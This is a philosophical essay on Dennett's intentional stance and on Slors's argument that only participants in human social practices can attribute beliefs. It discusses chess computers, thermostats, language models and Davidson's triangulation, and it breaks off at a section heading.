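# Whether the Intentional Stance Depends on Social Practices, and Whether AI Systems Can Have Goals

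## What the intentional stance is, and the two questions it raises

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. People take this stance towards one another all the time, as when someone sees a neighbour pick up an umbrella and supposes that the neighbour expects rain and wants to stay dry. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described the strategy in *Intentional Systems*, using a chess computer as his main example, and over the next two decades he developed it into an account of what beliefs and desires are. On that account, a thing has beliefs and goals if the strategy reliably predicts its behaviour, whatever it is made of.

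The intentional stance involves an attributor, who adopts the stance, and a target, towards which the attributor adopts it. People now dispute what can fill each role. In 2015 the philosopher Marc Slors argued that only participants in human socio-cultural practices can be attributors. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, have given people a practical reason to ask whether a machine can have goals.

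### Three ways to predict a chess computer

A chess player who knows her computer opponent's program can predict its next move by following the instructions step by step. Dennett calls this the design stance. The player ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that every part works as designed. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that most people predict when an alarm clock will ring in the same way. They look at where the hand is set and neither know nor care whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery.

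Using the physical stance means predicting what an object will do from its material state and the laws of nature. In principle, the player could trace the electrical effects of her move through the circuits to the computer's reply. Nobody does this with a working computer, because it involves far too many variables. People do use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that the machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in. Someone using the design stance couldn't predict this, because they would be assuming that the machine works.

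By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict their moves from the design. An opponent's best hope of predicting a move was to work out which one would be most rational, given the rules and the aim of winning. This approach, called the intentional stance, assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so a flaw in the program can make the prediction fail without warning. The prediction also depends on what information the player assumes the computer has. This may cover only the positions of the pieces, or also her inability to see four moves ahead and her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. She can change stance whenever she likes, treating the machine as an agent while playing it, as a design while improving it and as a physical object while repairing it.

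### From beliefs and desires to a prediction

Dennett later set out the strategy in four steps. The attributor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. She then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Next, she works out which desires it ought to have on the same grounds. Finally, she predicts that it will do what would further its goals if its beliefs were true.

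Dennett gives rules for working out which beliefs a system "ought" to have. An attributor should credit it with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. If a man watched someone load a gun, nobody will believe that he thought it was empty. The same man probably has no belief about the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in the room, though he could easily have counted, because the ratio does not bear on his interests. An attributor needs a special explanation of how a false belief arose, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the next barstool is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

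Someone attributing desires to a system starts with a short list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever the system believes is a means to these. Very specific desires usually require language. It is hard to see what could justify attributing a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelet and half a bottle of white Burgundy to a creature that could not ask for them in words.

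No single piece of behaviour is enough to establish what someone believes. In Dennett's example, a man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. An observer can break this circle by assuming that, on the whole, the man believes and wants what he ought to in his circumstances. She starts by assuming he is perfectly rational and lowers her estimate when he falls short, but his lapses don't change what counts as rational. Similarly, Dennett remarks, if a population of weak chess players made an average of three unnoticed illegal moves per game, nobody would conclude that they were playing a variant of chess that permits three.

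### Intentionality, content and goals

The stance takes its name from intentionality, the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of a belief about icebergs, which has this property even though icebergs themselves don't. The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano revived the term and held that all mental phenomena, and no physical ones, have this property.

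Aboutness differs from ordinary relations such as sitting next to someone. A belief can be about something that does not exist, as when children believe in Santa Claus, but nobody can sit next to a person who does not exist. Aboutness also depends on how the object is described. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, whoever sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but someone may hope that Jones will marry his sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will.

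Intentionality in this sense differs from intending to do something. An intention to catch a train has intentionality, but so does the belief that London is crowded, which involves no plan. Dennett capitalised the word in 1971 to distinguish the two. The content of a belief or desire is what is believed or desired. The content of a belief, such as that London is crowded, can be true or false, and the content of a desire can be fulfilled or unfulfilled. A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. Philosophers disagree about how much more a system needs before it really has goals, and Dennett requires less than most.

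### True believers, from the thermostat upwards

Dennett says that a "true believer" is any system whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" using the intentional strategy, and that there is nothing more to being one. Ten years earlier he was more guarded. He claimed only that ascribing beliefs to the chess computer works, and declined to say that it really has them.

The obvious worry is that everything meets the criterion. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the stance adds no predictive power. We already knew the lectern would stay put, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and computers, the stance often gives predictions that we couldn't practically get any other way.

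A thermostat is the simplest case. We can correctly predict when it will switch on the boiler by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. But it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, connected to different equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states mean little more than that something is too high or too low. Now suppose engineers give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, some geographical information, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition gives its internal states more functions and leaves fewer other settings in which the device would still work. Eventually only one interpretation of those states is practical, and Dennett is then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. He finds no point between thermostat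 and human being at which real belief begins.

Although the criterion concerns behaviour, only a system with a rich internal organisation could meet it for the range of beliefs that people have. Saying that a machine has goals conveys very little, because a thermostat also has goals by this criterion. It is more useful to know how many goals the machine has, how specific they are, and how far they persist when its surroundings change.

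### The Martian, and why goals are not in the eye of the beholder

Engineers can do without the intentional stance when they deal with a thermostat. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked what would follow if some beings could do without it when they dealt with us. Martians, for example, might use physics alone to predict every human movement, and even the ink marks that will record tomorrow's share prices. If humans are believers only because weaker minds find it useful to treat them as believers, then humans are not believers from the Martian point of view.

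Dennett replies that such Martians would miss something objective. They could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. The human overhears Mrs. Gardner on the telephone, asking her husband to pick up some wine because he is coming home within the hour with his boss. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating every turn and touch of the brakes along the route, and has no idea how the human did it with so little information.

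So on this view, belief is objective, although it can be discerned only from the intentional stance. People are free to adopt the stance or not, but there is a fact about how well it would work if they did.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that the Martian has missed more than a convenience, using a test from the mathematics of randomness. A series of n bits contains a pattern if some description shorter than n bits reproduces it. Take a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, a shorter description can give the repeating sequence in each row (ten black, ten white and so on) and then list the exceptions. As random noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than 900 bits, and the pattern is gone. Observers differ in which patterns they notice, but a series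 can pass the test even if no one has found the shorter description.

His next example is closer to a mind. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other is off. This rule is the grid's entire physics, and it allows perfect prediction. Yet one can in principle build a general-purpose computer on such a grid, out of something like ten trillion cells, and have it play chess. An observer who knows how the cells encode the moves can then predict the next move by asking which is best, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. This shortcut can fail, since the chess program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine.

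The philosopher Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. If so, everyday talk about beliefs might succeed only in the sense that its users agree to see it as successful. Dennett compares such talk with astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere. He observes that people have made money by selling astrological predictions, but never by betting on them. Someone who bets on what other people will do can win against opponents who share none of the bettor's assumptions, which is a good reply to the charge that the success is only a matter of agreement.

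Dennett accepts that when two interpretations predict a person's behavior equally well, there may be no further fact about which one gives her real beliefs. For example, two observers, Brown and Jones, might interpret the same woman, Ella, by schemes that are equally compact and equally successful over the years but disagree on crucial cases. Brown might predict her suicide where Jones does not. Each scheme makes some wrong predictions, which its user dismisses as noise. An observer can choose between the two patterns, but he has not made up either one. A complicated system may likewise have no single true goal to discover.

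Other critics accept that the patterns exist but doubt that they cause anything. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* says the most important reason the account has not won broad acceptance is that it seems to turn beliefs into abstract objects and treat the brain as the only cause. Dennett had already offered an answer. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what passers-by can understand from it affects the crowd more than changing the lettering. He thinks a belief is a cause if changing it changes the outcome. That will satisfy people who count whatever makes a testable difference as a cause, but not those who want a mechanism, which Dennett leaves to brain science.

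### Original and derived intentionality

An older reason for denying that machines have goals concerns where intentionality, or aboutness, comes from. The ink marks in an encyclopedia are about Napoleon only because people use them to write about him. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. Original intentionality does not come from anyone else, and many philosophers believe that human minds have it and artefacts cannot. On their view, a chess computer's goal of beating its opponent belongs, strictly speaking, to the people who built and use the computer.

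Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the idea with a vending machine that accepts American quarters. If its owners ship it to Panama, it will accept quarter-balboas, which American mints struck for some years from the same stock. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the internal state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter counts as a slug. The state's meaning depends on the job for which somebody selected the machine.

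Believers in original intentionality accept all this for vending machines, but Dennett also applies it to people. Suppose that Jones travels to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to a different species, and he sees one. Dennett thinks there need not be a fact about whether Jones mistakenly believes that he sees a horse or correctly believes that he sees the other animal. His opponents insist that there is one, even if nobody could ever find out what it is. A shopping list on paper has derived intentionality, and in his view so does whatever stores the same list in the shopper's brain, with evolution as the designer. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett recalls being surprised that philosophers dismissed his suggestion that human beings are survival machines for their genes, even though the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

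One can object that the list on paper, unlike the memory, needs a reader. But a theory that posits messages in the brain also needs something to read them, and Dennett had insisted since 1971 that such a theory must eventually replace these inner readers with plain mechanisms. Neither side has a conclusive argument. If Dennett is right, a machine's goals are not unreal just because designers gave it those goals, since natural selection gave people theirs. The machine must still pass the predictive test to count as having goals.

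### How developers make a language model

A language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers run it over an enormous amount of mostly human writing. At each position they compute the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next, and they adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the loss. The resulting network can continue almost any text, including text in which people reason, lie, plan and explain one another. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it further on examples of good answers, and then on scores. People or other models judge which of several answers is better, or a program checks whether the mathematics is right or the code runs, and the training makes high-scoring answers more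 likely. An agent is such a model running in a loop. Software carries out the commands the model writes, such as a web search or a change to a file, and feeds the results back as new text until the task ends. Developers therefore choose the loss and the scores, but they do not program the behaviour line by line, as the author of an early chess program did. Choosing a score also does not settle what the trained system's behaviour is organised to bring about.

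### Who can attribute goals, and what can have them

An ordinary chess program shows why these are separate questions. It is a good target because its opponent can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. But it is a poor candidate for an attributor, since it need not represent an opponent's mistaken belief or wish for a draw. It does assume that the other side will choose the strongest reply, which might seem like a weak form of the intentional stance, but it would search in the same way against a device that moved pieces at random.

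Dennett's remarks suggest that anything that attributes beliefs is also a target of the intentional stance, but that many targets attribute nothing. Mice and chess computers can be targets without having language, whereas Dennett wrote in 1971 that without intentional systems that talk, nothing would ascribe beliefs at all. He also argues that Martians who observe, predict and communicate must view themselves as intentional systems, even if they overlook that humans are too.

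Language models make the distinction easy to lose because they seem both to attribute mental states and to have mental states attributed to them. A model can write that Anna thinks her keys are in the drawer, which looks like attributing a belief. When a model works through a long task as an agent, its user can predict what it will do by supposing that it wants to finish. Evidence about the first case bears on whether the model can attribute beliefs, and evidence about the second on whether it has goals.

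The two questions may still be linked, depending on how one reads Dennett. In the 1971 paper, something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, which suggests that there would be no intentional systems if no one adopted the stance. By 1981, what matters is how well the stance would work if someone adopted it. On this later view, a chess program left running after the last human had died would have the same goals as before.

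## The argument that only participants in human practices can adopt the stance

Dennett's four steps require an attributor to work out which beliefs and desires a thing ought to have, and nobody could do this without already knowing what beliefs and desires are. Slors (2015), in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, argues that Dennett therefore cannot explain what it is to adopt the stance. Slors's own explanation is that people adopt it by taking part in a shared practice of talking about beliefs and desires, and he concludes that only humans can do so.

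He reached this view by asking how Dennett's theory would have to change to fit Hutto and Satne's (2015) larger programme. In *The natural origins of content*, they proposed a new way to explain how thoughts with content came to exist in a world that once had none.

### Why content seems to presuppose itself

In 1990 the philosopher John Haugeland sorted theories of content into three camps. Neo-Cartesians hold that individual minds have content before any social practice exists. Neo-behaviourists, of whom Dennett is the best known, explain content in terms of ascribing beliefs to things whose behaviour fits those beliefs. Neo-pragmatists hold that social practices create content, much as a community's customs turn a cup into a ritual object. Hutto and Satne find each theory unsatisfactory by itself and want to use parts of all three.

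In *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking*, Satne lays out a difficulty for the neo-pragmatist theory in four claims: thinking with content develops through taking part in social practices, taking part in them requires intelligence, intelligence requires intentionality, and intentionality requires content. Together, these claims mean that a child must already have contentful thoughts to join the practices that are supposed to give her those thoughts.

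Hutto and Satne reject the claim that intentionality requires content. If they are right, a creature can be intelligent enough to enter a practice before it has any thoughts that are true or false.

### The frog and the fly

The philosopher Fred Dretske used causation and history to explain how a state inside an animal can represent something outside it. When a frog flicks its tongue at a passing fly, a state inside the frog that varies with the presence of something outside triggers the flick. Dretske concluded that the state represents that thing because natural selection or learning has wired the state to trigger a useful response, and has done so because the state varies in this way.

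Hutto and Satne keep the appeal to evolutionary history but reject the claim that the frog represents what it snaps at. Frogs also snap at small, dark, moving objects other than flies, and they have no concepts for classing what they eat as food. Slors distinguishes succeeding in feeding yourself from getting things right. A frog that swallows a lead pellet fails to feed itself, but we cannot identify a particular sentence, such as "that is a fly" or "that is food", that it wrongly took to be true. Its behaviour is still directed at something. Hutto and Satne call this directedness without content ur-intentionality, and it exists whether or not anyone ascribes it.

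Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, defend the same view of basic minds. They accept that biological functions involve norms, since a frog's tongue mechanism can work well or badly. But they think content requires the more demanding norms that speakers accept when they answer to standards beyond themselves. They also claim that abilities like the frog's can be fully explained without mentioning representation.

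That last claim is doubtful. Natural selection explains why there are frogs that catch flies, but not how a particular frog gets its tongue to where the fly is about to be. Explaining that may require states that stand for the fly's position. Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being Clear on Content*, argues that the programme should allow for states that have content but fall short of beliefs and desires. Otherwise, he says, its success depends on the radical view that basic cognition involves no representation at all. The dispute also matters for attributors, because an animal with such intermediate states might represent where a rival is looking without belonging to any culture.

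### Being set up by other people

The philosopher Jesse Prinz describes the basic kind of intentionality as being "set up to be set off" by something. For example, flies set off a frog's response, and natural selection set the frog up that way because the response fed its ancestors. Learning can also set an animal up within its lifetime. Hutto and Satne add that people set one another up through teaching, and that a mechanism of social conformity gets the teaching started.

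Training by others greatly widens the range of things a person can respond to, so that it includes an outstretched hand, a household tool or a written word. Slors contrasts the frog's attitude to flies with his own attitude to the food on his plate in a fancy restaurant. His response depends on his culture, and expressing a belief about the food has consequences that help to fix what the belief means. On a neo-pragmatist view, someone who responds in this fine-grained way to other people and their artefacts has beliefs and desires. Slors therefore describes content as ur-intentionality that a culture has harnessed, though the underlying mechanism is the same as the frog's.

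Slors uses this idea to answer the charge that beliefs exist only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett had appealed to real patterns in behaviour, but Slors observes that philosophers still dispute what patterns are and in what sense they are real. He would rather base the reality of beliefs on ur-intentionality, which does not depend on ascription. Slors thinks Dennett can accept ur-intentionality even though he rejects original intentionality, because Dennett was attacking a view about the intentionality of beliefs, and ur-intentionality has no content.

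This answer may not improve on Dennett's, since philosophers dispute ur-intentionality as well. A real readiness to act also doesn't determine which belief a person has. Suppose a salesman always shakes hands when he meets someone. His readiness to do so is real, but it fits both the belief that refusing would be rude and the belief that refusing would lose him a sale. Something besides that readiness has to make one description better than the other. Similarly, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, find it hard to see how ur-intentionality and social practices could together produce content inside a person's mind, rather than content that other people ascribe.

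### Patients, agents and the Myth of Jones

Hutto and Satne distinguish intentional patients from intentional agents. A patient is a being whose behaviour others can aptly describe in terms of beliefs and desires. An agent, or attributor, is a being who can give such descriptions. People can adopt Dennett's stance towards a thermostat, but a thermostat is not a patient because, as Slors explains the term, patients take part in the social business of setting one another up.

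In principle, someone could be a patient without being an agent. Slors illustrates this with the Myth of Jones, a story Wilfrid Sellars published in 1956. Sellars imagines ancestors who talk about public things and recognise patterns in one another's behaviour, but cannot talk about thoughts. Then a genius called Jones proposes that inner episodes, rather like silent speech, lie behind people's intelligent behaviour. The others learn to ascribe such episodes to one another and eventually to themselves, which helps them predict and make use of one another's behaviour. Before Jones, these people trained and corrected one another, but none adopted the intentional stance.

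Slors finds it hard to imagine that human culture ever went through such a stage. He also passes on Hutto and Satne's warning that making patients and agents too similar blurs the line between ur-intentionality and content, while making them too different leads to the claim that only agents have intentionality.

The myth is also a problem for Slors. Jones needs his community's language, but he cannot learn to ascribe beliefs by joining a practice of ascribing them, because no such practice exists yet. He invents the idea as a theory, and the practice follows. If the story makes sense, it is possible to adopt the stance without first taking part in folk psychology, even though a myth is not evidence about prehistory.

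### The circularity argument in steps

Slors first made his case against Dennett in 1996, in a paper called *Why Dennett Cannot Explain What It Is to Adopt the Intentional Stance*, and gave a shorter version in 2015. The shorter version runs roughly as follows:

1. People can discern beliefs and desires only by adopting the intentional stance.
2. They therefore understand the concepts of belief and desire only because they can adopt it.
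3. So nobody can use those concepts to explain what adopting the stance is without arguing in a circle.
4. Calling the stance a way of predicting or explaining behaviour is not enough, because there are other ways of doing that.
5. A proper explanation must describe what people do when they adopt the stance. It must cover how they set one another up and how they use words such as "belief" and "desire".
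6. These activities belong to the human form of life, so to adopt the stance is to take part in that form of life.
7. Only humans can therefore adopt it.

Dennett himself holds the first step of the argument. The phrase "form of life" comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used it for the shared ways of acting that a language is part of.

### Dennett's animals

Dennett does not accept this conclusion. Slors takes him to hold, in a 1996 book, that many mammals and some birds can adopt the intentional stance. On this view, a creature can ascribe beliefs and desires without linguistic concepts. The stance therefore covers abilities ranging from a person ascribing a complicated political opinion to an animal keeping track of what another has "registered", which is about the least that could count as a belief.

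Dennett distinguishes adopting the intentional stance from detecting agency. In a 2006 passage that Slors quotes, he describes how animals that move around learn to ignore motion such as rustling leaves and swaying seaweed and to attend to the movements of other animals. An animal that startled at everything would never find food, and one that ignored dangerous movements would soon be eaten. Dennett says a "further good trick" is to anticipate what the other animal will do, by asking whether it will attack or flee, whether it has seen me yet, and whether it would prefer to go after my neighbour. He counts only this further trick as adopting the intentional stance.

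Slors replies that animals detect agency, whereas people ascribe beliefs, which takes interpretation as well as perception. But he admits it is debatable whether some of Dennett's examples involve only ur-intentionality. An animal that behaves differently when a predator has seen it is responding to something more specific than movement. If this counts as adopting the stance, Slors's conclusion is false. If it doesn't, his conclusion may still hold, but it concerns a more demanding ability than the one Dennett had in mind. Experiments with apes and infants can show how much of the ability exists without language, but not how much of it a creature needs to be an attributor.

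### Explaining the stance without the word "belief"

Slors is right that defining the intentional stance as whatever allows us to discern beliefs explains nothing. Defining colour vision as whatever allows us to see colours would be just as empty. But colour vision can be explained well by describing how eyes and brains compare light of different wavelengths. This explanation does not need the word "red", and it works for bees as well as for people. Slors can fairly ask for an equally informative account of the intentional stance, but that account need not describe human customs.

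The argument is weakest in the move from its fourth step to its fifth. "A way of predicting behaviour" is too broad a description of the stance, but Slors then turns directly to what people do in folk psychology, without asking whether someone could simply specify the way of predicting. For example, an attributor might keep track of an outcome and of a record of how things have appeared from the target's position, then predict whichever action would bring about the outcome if the record were accurate. This is very close to the fourth step in Dennett's own account of the stance, but it does not use the words "belief" and "desire".

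A mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left end and water at the right. The attributor considers two hypotheses. On the cheese hypothesis, the mouse's movements tend to bring it closer to the cheese, so it steps left nine times in ten. On the water hypothesis, it steps left only once in ten. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis g after the steps s is proportional to P(s | g) × P(g), the probability of those steps if g is true multiplied by the probability of g beforehand. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, three steps to the left make the odds (0.9/0.1)³, or 729 to 1, in favour of the cheese hypothesis. The attributor should then expect another step to the left with a probability of just under 0.9.

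The attributor can also predict the mouse's mistakes. Suppose someone moves the cheese while the mouse is looking away. If the attributor updates the mouse's record only with what comes into the mouse's line of sight, she will predict that the mouse will go to the old place.

A machine could carry out every part of this procedure. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that the intentional stance needs a foundation of this general kind, a theory of when it is right to explain behaviour by its goal. Without one, he wrote, the stance would merely express a liking for one way of talking, "a kind of dim poetry". He also thought that the broad notions of a goal and of registering something matter far more than the features specific to desires and beliefs.

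Slors could reply that the procedure is too simple to count as attributing beliefs. The mouse's record can be out of date, but the procedure doesn't treat it as a claim about the world that the mouse has got wrong. A list of outcomes and sight lines also won't show that a woman believes her brother owes her an apology, because attributing that belief requires knowing something about families, insults and apologies.

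This is a good reason to think that anyone who interprets people must know a lot about human life. But someone may be able to know about human life without taking part in it, and interpreting a mouse does not require knowing about apologies.

### Is the stance more like division or marriage?

Even a perfect description of how people adopt the stance would not show that nothing else can adopt it. We can describe exactly how schoolchildren do long division without learning whether a calculator can divide. Slors's argument works only if adopting the stance is more like getting married, which is possible only within an institution. A parrot that says "I do" at the right moment has not married anyone, because it cannot take part in that institution.

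Slors bases his claim that only participants in human practices can adopt the stance on the neo-pragmatist view that the concept of belief gets its meaning from the way people use it in their practices. A creature outside those practices would then lack the concept, however good its predictions were. Slors takes this view from Hutto and Satne and gives no separate argument for it here, though Donald Davidson and Robert Brandom have defended more general arguments that thought depends on other people. Dennett, however, judges the stance by how well it predicts, and this doesn't seem to require membership in a community, since a person can correctly predict what a stranger will do without being accepted by the stranger's community.

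Slors may also be unable to meet the demand he makes of Dennett. He expects the eventual description of folk psychology to include social rules, the inferences people draw, and the difference in "direction of fit" between beliefs and desires. A belief that does not match the world is mistaken, whereas a desire that does not match it is merely unfulfilled. But describing people as drawing inferences, or as following a rule rather than happening to conform to it, already attributes thoughts to them. So the description seems to rely on the intentional stance.

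One way around this is to describe the practice in terms of ur-intentionality alone. Satne sketches how such a description might begin. The members of an early human group conform to one another's behaviour and coordinate what they do. They respond emotionally to approval and disapproval, without having to represent a rule or what anyone else is thinking. She criticises the psychologist Michael Tomasello for starting with something much richer. On his account, early humans who hunted together needed to know each other's goals, and each had to know that the other knew. In Satne's view, this presupposes the kind of thought he is trying to explain.

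Her description seems to avoid the circularity. But other social animals may also be able to conform, coordinate and react to approval. Slors therefore has to add a condition that excludes them, and the obvious ones, such as grasping a rule or knowing what someone thinks, bring back the intentional terms. He acknowledges that the full description may be "unbelievably difficult" to produce, and claims only that the idea of one is not mysterious.

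### Who can take part

Even if adopting the stance means taking part in a human practice, the conclusion that only humans can adopt it also requires that only humans can take part in human practices. Slors does not argue for this further premise. He moves straight from the claim that the stance is a product of culture to the conclusion that no other species can use it.

A "human practice" could mean a practice that humans created or one that only humans could ever join. Chess is a human practice in the first sense, yet we ordinarily say that computers play it. Some philosophers would object that a computer does not really play because it does not hold itself to the rules. A similar objection might apply to non-humans that use folk psychology, but it would need an argument. Even if no non-human takes part in folk psychology now, it would not follow that none ever could.

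Slors's account suggests that participants in human practices respond to training by others and train others in turn. They are also familiar with human life and can use the language of beliefs and desires, or at least ascribe such states implicitly. One could look for each of these features in a particular animal or machine, since none is defined by species.

Young children complicate this argument. In *The intentional stance and cultural learning*, Michael proposes that they use the intentional stance to learn from adults. Learning makes them more like the adults around them, and so easier for other people to interpret. Michael suggests that this feedback loop partly explains why the stance works so well on people. If he is right, children adopt the stance before they have mastered their culture, and using it helps them to do so.

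Slors could say that children are participants from birth because adults are already training them. But people also train puppies from birth, so by that standard puppies would be participants too. He could instead say that young children don't yet ascribe beliefs, but then he again needs to say where agency detection ends and the intentional stance begins.

Slors discusses no non-human attributors except animals. He mentions the thermostat and the macromolecule as possible targets of the stance, to show how far Dennett has separated it from human life, but he does not discuss any AI system. His conclusion rules out AI attributors only because it says "only humans". He does not consider whether a language model, which has learned from human text and been corrected by people, can take part in folk psychology.

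### Norms in animals and the problem of truth

One way to supply the missing premise would be to show that only humans have norms of their own, as Haugeland believed. We say that a heart is supposed to pump blood, but the heart does not hold itself to that standard. He thought the same was true of animals and robots, and called their intentionality "ersatz".

Kiverstein and Rietveld think his requirement is too strict. A weaver bird can knot its nesting materials together well or badly, and it adjusts when its grip on them is poor. The standard comes from the bird's own way of life, and no observer has to supply it. If so, having norms does not set humans apart, though having norms of truth still might.

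Kiverstein and Rietveld also object that ur-intentionality is a poor description of animals. It takes little to have targeted responses, they say, since thermostats and missile guidance systems have them. Hutto and Satne could answer that neither device owes its responses to natural selection or to anything it has learned. That answer would not help with the further objection that, at any moment, an animal is ready to act in several ways. When a rabbit nibbling a carrot hears a rustle in the bushes, the nearby hole becomes more attractive, but the carrot still matters to some degree. A list of triggers and responses leaves out this constant shift in what matters. Kiverstein and Rietveld replace ur-intentionality with "skilled intentionality", a responsiveness to the possibilities for action that matter to an individual, given its needs and abilities. They treat language as a further skill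 of the same sort.

These objections count more against the theory of ur-intentionality than against the claim that only humans can be attributors. Kiverstein and Rietveld agree that questions of truth matter in human life and not in the lives of other animals. Someone could accept everything they say about rabbits and weaver birds and still believe that only people ascribe beliefs.

They raise a harder problem about truth, which also comes from Haugeland. Most members of a community can be wrong about the number of planets, but it makes little sense to say that most of them greet one another wrongly, because the community decides what counts as a proper greeting. Hutto and Satne seem to agree that truth is not a matter of consensus. It is then hard to see how social conformity could produce thoughts that are true or false. The problem affects Slors too. Anyone who ascribes a false belief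 has to distinguish what the other person accepts from what is true, and training people to agree with one another does not obviously teach them that difference.

Kiverstein and Rietveld answer that human practices involve the material world as well as other people. For example, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier posited a planet between Mercury and the Sun that turned out not to exist. Their answer explains how people who already make claims about the world discover their mistakes, but not how they came to make claims in the first place. *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* draws a more drastic lesson from the state of the debate and urges philosophers to take seriously the view that no thoughts have content.

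Hutto and Satne's paper drew fifteen replies. Their *Introduction* (2015) to the issue previewed these replies but left detailed answers for future work. Hutto and Myin later addressed two of the objections. Some critics had objected that the theory leaves an evolutionary gap between minds without content and minds with it. Hutto and Myin reply that the story has "kinks" but no breaks, because new social practices could produce content without changing the basic character of cognition.

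The philosopher Carl Sachs, commenting on their summary, worried that this still splits the mind in two. He compared it to chessboxing, in which players alternate between chess and boxing, whereas looking at something and judging what it is seems to be a single activity. Slors's idea of harnessing partly answers this worry, since on his view the same mechanism is at work throughout.

Other critics argued that if biology cannot explain content, social practices cannot either. Hutto and Myin answer that a social explanation can draw on more resources, including anthropology, developmental and comparative psychology, and social neuroscience. These fields can certainly explain more about how people learn to conform. But Haugeland asked how conformity could ever amount to a standard of truth, and Hutto and Myin say they have so far given only a broad outline of their positive account.

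## The wider argument that thought depends on shared norms

Slors borrowed the idea that beliefs depend on social practices, which Donald Davidson and Robert Brandom had argued for. Both held that a creature can have beliefs only if it can also treat others as having them. This links the two questions that seemed separate in the case of the chess computer. If either philosopher is right, something that cannot attribute beliefs to others does not really have beliefs, however well we can predict its behaviour by taking the intentional stance.

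### Davidson on error and communication

Davidson held in *Rational Animals* (1982) that what makes an animal rational is having propositional attitudes, which are states such as beliefs, hopes and fears whose content can be put in a sentence that is true or false. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011), summarises the essay's conclusion as the claim that a creature has propositional attitudes if and only if it can speak a language and interpret other speakers.

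Davidson's argument has two main steps. He first claims that nobody can have a belief without understanding that beliefs can be mistaken. Suppose a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. He is surprised, and Davidson thinks that surprise, unlike merely being startled, involves noticing the difference between what one believed and what is true.

Murphy's teaching page *Donald Davidson* illustrates this step with the hammer orchid, whose lip looks like a female wasp. A male wasp tries to mate with it and spreads the orchid's pollen. Whether the wasp has made a mistake depends on whether it was trying to copulate or to produce offspring, but that distinction doesn't exist for a wasp. A man who tried to mate with a plant that looked like a woman would be different, because he might have believed it was a woman, known it was a plant, or been too drunk to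 care.

The wasp is an easy case for Davidson. A dog that digs for a bone, finds nothing and tries the next flower bed is a harder one, because it has responded to a mismatch between its expectations and the world. Davidson needs to show that the dog could not do this without thinking of its earlier state as a belief, and the dog's surprise alone does not show that. Brandom, who agrees with much of Davidson's picture, drops the requirement that a creature think of its own states as beliefs.

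Davidson then argues that a creature can get the idea of a mistake only by communicating. He compares this to triangulation, in which a surveyor calculates the distance to an object from two angles and a baseline of known length. In Davidson's version, two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses. The object is where the lines from the two creatures meet, which helps to explain why a thought is about a lion and not about the light reaching one creature's eye.

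Murphy imagines two monkeys that scream when they see a lion and climb a tree when they hear the other scream. One evening, in poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other now has an example of a wrong response, and the pair may develop a way of reacting to such responses. A lone monkey that stayed on the ground would have an unpleasant experience, but on Davidson's view it could not think that it had made a mistake.

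The second monkey provides a contrast, but the monkeys' disagreement does not show which of them is wrong. We know which one is wrong because Murphy has told us there is a lion. A lone animal could get a similar contrast by looking again in better light. In 1967 the philosopher Robert Kirk went further and imagined a species of ingenious engineers with neither language nor society. If such creatures could test a bridge, watch it fall and build a better one, it would be hard to deny that they had learned they were wrong about something.

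Davidson requires only that the two communicators interpret each other, not that they share a language or a set of conventions. Brandom requires more, because he thinks content comes from norms.

### The interpreter's own thoughts

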